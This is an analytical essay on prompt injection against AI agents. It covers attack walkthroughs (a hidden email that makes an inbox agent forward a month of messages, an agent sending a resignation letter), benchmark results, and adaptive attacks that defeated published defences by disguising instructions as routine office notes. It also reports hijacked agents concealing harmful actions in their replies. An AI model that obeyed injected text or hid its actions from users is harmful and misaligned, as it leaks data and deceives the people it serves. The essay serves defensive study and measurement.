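# Will prompt injection be solved before AI agents are trusted with high-stakes work?

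## Prompt injection, and what would count as solving it in time

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in an email, web page, shared document or calendar invitation, and the model then acts for the attacker. If the software can only answer questions, the usual result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. If it can also send mail, edit files or spend money, the attacker may be able to make it do those things.

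Simon Willison named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which a sentence submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) described the indirect form, in which the hostile text arrives inside material that the software fetches for an innocent user. The problem is still open, as the security researcher Ariel Fogel warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Fogel adds that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real actions. Whether anyone will solve the problem before people let AI systems take costly or irreversible actions unchecked depends heavily on what "solve" and "before" mean.

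### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as an email account, a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. The model only turns text into more text, and an ordinary program around it runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model writes either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies to the user, which may take hundreds of rounds.

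Prompt injection arises because the contents of a web page or an email are appended to the same sequence of text as the user's orders. The model has no separate channel for them. Developers try to keep the parts distinct with role tags, which label each passage as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. The tags also indicate how much authority each passage has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tag for tool output as marking material that the model should take into account but never obey.

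But a tag is only more text, and the model has to learn to use it to tell where other text came from. Ye and colleagues measured how well models do this by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. In one model, text in the style of a user's message scored 99.7% as user text under the correct tag and still scored 87.6% under the tag for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but an experiment on a related attack suggests that the confusion helps attacks succeed. When the researchers reworded the hostile text to keep its argument but drop the imitated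 style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. In the Centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next piece of text. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. They can normally repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that they may not be repairable.

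### One attack, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an attacker who sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions for any agent that reads it to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker only has to send the email, and doesn't need a password or access to the victim's computer.

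Some time later the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The model requests the email tool, and the program fetches the messages, including the hostile one, appends them all to the prompt, and queries the model again. If the model writes a summary, the attack has failed, but if it writes a request to forward a month of messages, the program runs it, because the request is well-formed and the agent has permission to use that tool. The model can then finish the summary, so the user may notice nothing.

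OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a variant that the company found in its own testing of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

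Both cases are indirect injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third party and the user is the victim. In direct injection, the person typing is the attacker and the victim is whoever built the application. Willison records an early case in which members of the public got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to post absurdities and threats. Willison (2024) reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the safety rules trained into the model itself, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon, and "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the joining of trusted and untrusted text. Ye and colleagues, however, also count jailbreaks as injections when a user's message imitates a higher-ranking role.

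The difference matters because progress against jailbreaking may not carry over to prompt injection. A model that refuses every harmful request could still forward email for an attacker, because forwarding email is an ordinary request that becomes harmful only because of who asked.

### Three meanings of "solved"

The most demanding meaning is elimination, where no injected text can make a general-purpose agent act against its user. An inbox agent that met this standard could not be hijacked by the forwarding email or any other email that anyone could write. Pessimists about prompt injection mostly have elimination in mind. David C thinks it very possible that the attack will never be totally mitigated. OpenAI expects that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to the scams that people fall for online.

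Confinement is a weaker standard, under which the system's design guarantees that injected text cannot cause certain specified harms, even if the model is completely fooled. Suppose the program around the inbox agent withholds the sending tool whenever the agent is reading mail from strangers. The hostile email may still fool the model into requesting the forwarding, but the program has no sending tool to run, so the messages are not forwarded. David C recommends working on limits like this, which do not depend on a language model, over trying to keep hostile text out.

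The same agent still fails the test of elimination, because a fooled model can leave an urgent message out of the summary or falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank details. Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated summaries among the threats in 2023. The guarantee also covers only the harms the designer listed. If the designer blocked sending but forgot about deletion, an attacker could empty the inbox without violating the guarantee.

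The least demanding meaning of "solved" is a tolerable rate. Attacks still work, but so rarely or at so little cost that people accept the loss, as banks and shops accept some card fraud. Suppose an inbox agent with no confinement is hijacked by one in 10,000 hostile emails. The expected yearly loss is the number of hostile emails, times that rate, times the cost of each success. With 1,000 hostile emails a year and $500 lost per success, that comes to $50, which most users would accept. For a law firm that receives as many hostile emails but would lose $5 million if its clients' files leaked, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Whether a rate is tolerable therefore depends on how many attacks there are and how much each success costs. Attackers can also be expected to send more where the returns are better.

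An agent can therefore have either a tolerable rate or a guarantee without the other; the emptied inbox is a case of a guarantee without a tolerable rate. Elimination would provide both, which is presumably why people think of it first. It is also the hardest of the three to establish, because no number of failed attacks shows that the next one will fail.

### Levels of authority, and the word "before"

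How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The inbox agent could have any of four levels of authority.

| Level of authority | What the inbox agent may do | What a successful injection can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Read and summarise mail | Mislead the user |
| Reversible actions | Label and archive messages, write drafts | Cause disorder that the user can undo |
| Irreversible actions with approval | Send mail or pay an invoice once a person confirms | Put a harmful action in front of a person who may approve it |
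| Irreversible actions without approval | Send mail or pay an invoice by itself | Leak the mail or spend the money at once |

An agent has high-stakes autonomy if it reads untrusted content and has the authority described in the bottom row, or any other authority to take potentially damaging actions without a person approving each one. Untrusted content is anything that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written, including nearly all email and web pages.

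An agent that can open any web address does more than read, because the request to an address can itself carry private information out. Whether a harm is reversible is also partly a matter of judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the harm that failure would do, and places managing financial accounts in a class of significant but recoverable harm. A test run by the security company Gray Swan, and reported by Anthropic, counts unintended financial transactions among irreversible harms. Both classifications are defensible, because a bank can sometimes recover a payment, but only if somebody notices in time.

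Approval can fail when people stop checking what they approve. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and advises users to check these requests carefully. But Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting what the machine proposes, as the characteristic problems of keeping a person in the loop. A person who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day has moved the agent close to the bottom row. Automated approval doesn't count either. Anthropic describes a mode of its coding agent, now the default, in which a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. This is a safeguard, meaning a check outside the model, and it may be a good one, but no person has approved the actions it lets through.

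Three meanings of "solved" and four levels of authority make twelve versions of the question, which may have different answers. Some can already be answered. Prompt injection had not been eliminated when agents began reading inboxes and sending mail with a user's approval. Atlas could do both in December 2025, when OpenAI called prompt injection an open challenge that would take years more work. The versions about irreversible action without approval are harder to answer. Confinement may come in time for an agent that reorders printer paper from one supplier under a spending cap, because a designer can list the possible harms and block them. Nobody can write that list with much confidence for an agent with full access to an executive's email, calendar and bank account. Whether a tolerable rate comes in time depends on the loss at stake and on the rate itself, so answering that version requires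 a way to measure the rate.

### Measuring how often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The two can differ widely. Anthropic reports a test in which Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the safeguards specific to prompt injection, the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 9.26% by the first definition and 78% (31 of the 40 scenarios) by the second. Nearly all of the answers came from an older model, to which another safeguard reroutes some requests.

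Attackers can usually try again, so the quantity that matters is often success within k attempts. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Lowering the success rate to 0.1% delays a persistent attacker but doesn't make the system safe, because the chance still reaches 63% after about a thousand attempts.

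The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. In the coding test, p was 9.26%, so the formula predicts that 200 attempts would break practically every scenario, but nine of the 40 were never broken. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. If attacks succeeded 18% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average would be 9%, but only half the scenarios could ever be broken. Using an average rate in the formula therefore overstates how many scenarios an attacker can break and hides the ones that break easily. Anthropic ran a similar test on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that 13% of scenarios would be broken, and two of 14 were. This is only weak support for the formula because it rests on two successes.

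Attacks can also resemble one another. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of attacks found by a red team, the people or programs that test a system by attacking it, may be a single attack repeated many times. The hundredth copy of an attack that has already failed 99 times adds much less than the formula implies.

Outside the laboratory, the dependence can work against the defender. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Human readers would vary in how wary they are, but agents running on the same model share its vulnerabilities. A 0.1% success rate could therefore mean that every campaign compromises one inbox in a thousand, or that nearly all campaigns fail but one in a thousand compromises almost every inbox.

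## Results on fixed sets of attacks, 2024 to 2026

The easiest way to measure how often prompt injection succeeds is to write a set of attacks in advance and run it unchanged against every model. Anyone with the set can repeat the test, and the results can be compared across models. On these tests, success rates fell quickly during 2026 and are now zero for some agents with safeguards. How much these results show about an agent's security depends on who wrote the attacks and when.

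### The defences being scored

Developers train the model itself to resist injected text, and they also put checks around it.

One kind of training, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy", teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The developer builds conversations in which a low-ranking passage, such as the output of a tool, contradicts a higher-ranking one, such as the user's request, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranking one. This is how the model learns to act on role tags. The training has the same weakness as the tags, because a model that mistakes an email for a message from its user will rank the email too high.

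SecAlign, a method that Meta has applied to a large open model, trains a model to prefer some answers over others. For each of many prompts that contain an injection, the developer prepares one answer that does the user's task and one that obeys the injected text. Training then makes the first answer more probable relative to the second. The method is limited because the pairs only cover attacks that somebody thought to include.

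Training against an automated attacker, as OpenAI does with its browser agent, Atlas, is meant to widen that coverage. The attacking model that came up with the resignation-letter email searches for attacks that work. OpenAI trains the agent to resist them and then repeats the search on the new version, but the agent still learns only from the attacks the search finds.

Safeguards work outside the model. Anthropic's "prompt injection probes" inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier checks the actions the model requests and blocks those that seem dangerous. Anthropic offers the two together as "auto mode". With the hostile email in the inbox, a probe could flag the message when the program fetches it. If the probe missed it, the classifier could still block the request to forward a month of mail.

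Anthropic argues for having both layers because an attack must defeat each of them independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks would get past both. But the misses may well be related, because an email written to resemble routine office business could make both the incoming text and the outgoing request look innocent.

The simplest defence is a paragraph in the agent's standing instructions telling the model to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any orders in them.

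### What the safeguards add

In July 2026 Anthropic published results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on three kinds of work. The model used extended thinking in all three, meaning it wrote out its reasoning before it acted.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: 10 attempts on each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% (auto mode) | 81 and 1 |
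| Coding: 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios | 7.03% | 2.09% (probes only) | 23 and 15 |
| Computer use through the screen: 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios | 7.14% | 5.11% (probes only) | 7 and 8 |

In the browser, auto mode cut the attack success rate about 400-fold. Probes alone cut successful attacks by 70% in coding and by less than a third in computer use. The number of broken scenarios in computer use rose from seven to eight, probably by chance. The action classifier may not account for all of the difference between the browser and the other two settings, because the tests also used different attacks. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, while Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, produced the others and had twenty times as many attempts at each scenario.

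The word "safeguards" also refers to different protections at different times. When Opus 4.8 came out in May, Anthropic put its browser rate with safeguards at 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The 0.08% figure for the same model came two months later, under auto mode, which Anthropic describes as its strongest set of protections. The 31.5% rate was measured without the probes, a configuration no customer runs in Claude Cowork, the product used in the test, because Cowork always has them on.

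Anthropic gives no utility figure alongside these results. A classifier that blocked every action would also score zero, so a buyer cannot tell from the tables alone how much legitimate work the safeguards stop.

One safeguard can also undermine another. In July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the coding test succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 2.68% for the same model on the same number of scenarios. Between the two tests, Anthropic had begun requiring outside testers to leave on the classifiers that guard against misuse for hacking. Those classifiers rerouted 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, which is much easier to fool. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no requests rerouted, stayed at 0.3%. The classifiers had apparently made the agent more vulnerable to attacks by third parties, and Anthropic says it is working on the interaction.

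### From AgentDojo to a public competition

Much of this testing follows the pattern set by AgentDojo, released in 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent a legitimate task and plants an instruction in the output of one of the agent's tools. The tester then grades separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it carried out the planted instruction. The tools are simulated services such as email, banking and shopping. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises them as far tidier than the open-ended command line that many agents now use.

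Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark drew its attacks from a public contest. Anthropic retired it in 2026 because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the test could no longer distinguish a new model from its predecessor. A fixed set of attacks loses value this way even if nobody cheats, and developers can also train on the attacks once they circulate. Gray Swan has responded by continuing to collect new attacks.

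*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition that began the current series. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan ran the competition and wrote the paper, whose co-authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

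The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. Each scenario froze a conversation partway through a legitimate task and left one slot for the attacker to fill, such as the body of an email or a code comment. The attacker could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. In one scenario, the agent was sorting a user's mail and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

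Most scenarios also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged the reply. Participants saw the models under random names, which made it harder to concentrate attacks on a well-known one.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of effective attacks.

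Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection, because a real attacker would rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent had. The developers' safeguards were also switched off, and most of the models ran with thinking turned off. But the scoring rules lower the rates. The denominator includes every exploratory try, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit for judgement succeeded. An attack also counted only if the agent hid the harmful action, which lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in between 1% and 3% of attempts. For irreversible actions such as deleting files, the rates that include unconcealed actions are the relevant ones, because the user loses the files whether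 or not the agent mentions it.

### Attacks that transfer, and models that resist

Gray Swan then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

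For comparison, when Gray Swan reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, about half or more succeeded again. Attacks that could beat the strongest model therefore worked about as often on another developer's model as on their original target. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

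Attackers with small budgets can practise unnoticed on a free model on their own computers, but the attacks that succeed there are of little use against the best commercial models. To attack those, they have to practise on a comparably robust model, which usually runs on a company's servers, where repeated attempts may attract attention. However, an attack that succeeds on such a model will probably work against almost any model.

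In two studies, more capable models were only slightly more robust to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which means capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates. With 13 models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a mild positive one. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, −0.28, using 19 models and a different test of knowledge.

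Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Claude Mythos 5, which belongs to the company's most capable class, and in 0.93% on the smaller Sonnet 5. The rate for an earlier Mythos model was 5.9%, according to VentureBeat.

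Larger models often do better than smaller ones in the same family, as Opus 4.5 did compared with Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training recipe matters more than raw ability. That seems right, and it means developers have to work to make each new model robust.

Thinking before acting has no consistent effect either. It lowered the transfer rate on Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%, but in the browser test it raised the rate on Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%.

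### A benchmark whose contents change

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times and builds a benchmark from the attacks it collects. For the version based on the first quarter of 2026, it selected 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, favouring those that had worked on several models. The main score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds. By September, Gray Swan had added attacks from the second quarter, bringing the set to 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Anthropic published results for both versions. A dash in the table means only that Anthropic's text gives no figure.

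| Model | First-quarter set, success within 15 attempts | Enlarged set, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Best model from another developer | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The Claude figures of 5.5%, 2.0% and 1.0% don't form a single series, because the two columns aren't comparable. Opus 5 appears in both, and its rate more than doubled from one to the other. Between the two, Anthropic added scenarios and attacks. It also stopped reporting models that the competitors had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. The misuse classifiers were now on as well, so some requests went to older models. This rerouting probably explains little of the rise, since Anthropic found that attacks on Fable 5.1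 succeeded about as often on rerouted requests (0.06%) as on the rest (0.07%). More likely, the rate rose because the newer attacks are better.

Rates can therefore be compared fairly only within a column. On the first-quarter set, Opus 5's rate was a little over a third of Opus 4.8's, and on the enlarged set, Fable 5.1's rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's. If each ratio held on both sets, Anthropic cut the rate about thirteenfold between the end of May and the beginning of September. This figure is rough because Fable 5.1's score rests on five successes in 7,124 runs, and luck could easily have halved or doubled that number.

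Other developers' models did much worse. On the first-quarter set, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0%, close to the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT 5.5. Two other versions of GPT 5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. On the enlarged set, most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%.

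Anthropic has an interest in publishing this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the enlarged benchmark, and the conditions did not obviously favour Claude. The Claude models ran without safeguards against prompt injection, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with whatever protection that includes. However, Gray Swan gave laboratories in the original competition the attacks that had worked on their own models. If a laboratory trains on those attacks, its next model may do better on similar ones than on new ones.

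The benchmark also doesn't reliably show which kind of work is safest. Most of its successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding. In Shade's tests, far more attacks succeeded in coding than in computer use, and nearly all the coding answers came from the older fallback model. A stronger version of Shade succeeded in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios.

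Gray Swan discovered that some runs that earlier documents described as "without thinking" had used thinking. With the setting corrected, the attack success rate against Opus 5 in the computer-use test without thinking rose from 0.39% to 3.57%.

Outsiders can catch such problems only if a developer publishes enough detail, and developers vary in how much they publish. In March 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not break down success rates by type of work or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute rates. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, reported results only for the connectors that link the model to outside services, and only for attacks that OpenAI already knew. Public comparisons between laboratories therefore rely heavily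 on one security company's benchmark, as reported by one of the laboratories it ranks.

### Open-weight models and an academic test

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it decides which safeguards to use, if any, so how the model behaves without them matters more. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight models, including Beam, which their company, Reflection, released in November. They adapted AgentDojo to their own software and ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. Every attack used the same template, a message in a tool's output, written as if it came from the user, that asked the agent to do something else first.

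The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, but it succeeded in 3.1% of tasks against Beam, 32.5% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. The rate for DeepSeek's previous Flash model was 17.9%, so one update brought it to zero on this test. Attacks also interfered with legitimate work. Inkling completed 83.5% of its tasks without an attack and 51.2% under attack. A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an agent that does little is hard to hijack. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had a rate of only 1.2%, but it completed just 61% of its tasks even without an attack.

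Reflection then added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool outputs as data. Inkling's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, GPT-OSS-120B's from 32.5% to 5.2%, and Beam's from 3.1% to 0.3%. Utility fell by about five percentage points for the worst-affected model and by one or two for most.

The result is also what one would expect against this attack, because the policy warns the model about instructions in tool outputs and the attack is an undisguised instruction in a tool output. Reflection cautions that the result does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt to the model or the policy. When Gray Swan's Shade attacked Beam with up to 200 attempts per scenario, few attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios.

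The academic benchmark INFUSE tests agents under harder conditions. Nguyen and colleagues give each agent a command line inside an isolated computer and ask it to complete one of 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. They hide attacks where the agent would come across them while working, including in file names, configuration files and the output of programs the agent runs. The goals of the 56 attacks include stealing credentials, creating administrator accounts and inserting corrupted software packages.

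Across 19 models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. These rates are higher than Gray Swan's, partly because of differences in the models and the scoring. The 19 models include small and old ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The language model that judged the runs also counted an attack as successful if it influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the damage was incomplete. A stricter automatic check of what happened on the computer gave a success rate of 15.4%.

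Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of cases chosen because attacks on them worked unusually often, 58.2% of the time. Off-the-shelf guard models, which are classifiers built to detect unsafe chat, only reduced this to about 44%. One likely reason is that an injected request often looks harmless out of context. Stricter wording in the agent's instructions cut the rate to 14.3%, though it noticeably reduced some models' utility. This agrees with Reflection's finding about the value of a simple policy.

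### Why a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5 did less than predicted

Many of these scores allow repeated attempts, which can raise an attacker's chance of success considerably. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's chance rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

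If attempts were independent, the formula for success within k attempts would give

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The first prediction is a little high. The second is much too high, since it implied that the attacker would almost certainly succeed within a hundred attempts, and the attacker failed more than a third of the time.

A simple assumption repairs both. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios cannot be broken by these attacks at all, and that each attempt on the remaining 63% works with a probability of 7.46%. The average over all scenarios is still 4.7%, because 0.63 × 7.46% = 4.7%. But the predictions become

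0.63 × (1 − 0.9254^10) ≈ 34%

0.63 × (1 − 0.9254^100) ≈ 63%

The 63% and 7.46% figures come from fitting the first and last measurements, so only the middle measurement tests the assumption. The predicted value is within half a percentage point of it. Similarities among the attacks could also explain part of the shortfall.

If the assumption is roughly right, the average doesn't match anyone's actual risk. An agent that resembles the breakable scenarios has a 54% chance of being compromised within ten attempts, and is almost certain to be compromised within a hundred. An agent that resembles the others is safe from these attacks, but users can't tell from the published score which kind they have.

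A hundred attempts also can't distinguish a scenario that never breaks from one that breaks very rarely. If each attempt on the toughest 37% of scenarios had a one in 10,000 chance of working, the score at a hundred attempts would rise by less than half a point, too little to notice. But after 10,000 attempts, the attacker would have broken about 86% of all scenarios instead of 63%.

### What zero successes in 1,290 attempts can show

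In the July browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The test consisted of ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 attempts for each setting of the model. Coverage was enthusiastic, and The Decoder titled its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero. The usual way to find out what they do imply is to ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean result became implausible, say less than 5% likely. If the attempts are independent, the limit satisfies

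(1 − p)^1290 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.23%. The result is therefore consistent with any rate from zero up to about one in 430. At the upper end of that range, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting in.

Attempts on the same scenario often seem to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent is too generous. With Opus 5's safeguards off, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, or about 48. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have touched around 40 of the 129 scenarios, but they all came from 11. Ten attempts on one scenario therefore provide much less information than ten separate scenarios would. In the extreme case, where all ten always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 129 trials, and the upper limit on the success rate with safeguards on would be 2.3%. If attempts cluster as strongly with the safeguards on as they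 did with them off, a rough correction puts the limit near 1%.

The same calculation applies to the previous model, Opus 4.8. In auto mode, one attack succeeded in 1,290 attempts, which is consistent with rates up to about 0.37% if the attempts were independent. The difference between one success and none is therefore no evidence that the newer model is safer with its safeguards on. The evidence that it is safer comes from the tests without safeguards, where the gap between 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for the newer model is far too large to be chance.

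Whether a rate of 0.23% or 1% is low enough depends on the harm a successful attack could do. In the earlier calculation of tolerable losses, one hostile email in 10,000 succeeded against the inbox agent, and even that rate was too high for a law firm with $5 million at risk. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes.

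All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. In a September version with 110 scenarios, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 again scored zero in auto mode. But Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones, rather than studying auto mode and revising the attacks until one got through. The zero scores therefore set no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who does adapt to auto mode.

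## Results when the attacker adapts to the defence

Attackers can try again after a failure, and when researchers have let them adapt their attacks to a particular defence, success rates have often risen from near zero to above 90%. AI labs now build their own automated attackers and train their models to resist them. This helps, but it isn't clear that defences are improving faster than attacks.

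### How an attack adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the target, scores the results, and uses the scores to choose the next ones. In a search, a language model rewrites the candidates that came closest to working and drops the rest. In reinforcement learning, each round updates the attacking model's weights so that it is more likely to write the kind of text that worked. Gradient methods use the target's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help, but they are still unreliable on text. Human attackers follow the same loop by trial and error.

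The attacker may also know how the defence works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers tend to call such an attacker adaptive, while security researchers use the word for one that learns from repeated attempts. The strongest attackers know the defence and also learn from their attempts.

Suppose a developer trains the inbox agent's filter on thousands of hostile emails, most of which openly order the agent to ignore its user. The filter learns to recognise such orders and scores almost perfectly on a fixed set of similar emails. An adaptive attacker whose first email is blocked tries one that reads like a routine office notice, and keeps whatever gets further. Repeating this process leads the attacker towards the filter's weaknesses, which a fixed set may miss because its emails were chosen without regard to the defence.

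### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
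| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% each |
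| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the content makes a model forget a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign, Meta's implementation of SecAlign, let through 2%.

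These defences failed because of how they were designed. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attacker presents the harmful action as a step the task requires. The classifiers look for text that seems hostile, but many successful attacks read like ordinary workplace notes. A classifier strict enough to stop those would also block a lot of legitimate mail. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and assumes that any action appearing in both runs came from injected text. The search had no information about how MELON works, but it found attacks that took effect only in the first run, so MELON missed them.

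Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time, though this compares hundreds of people with one program.

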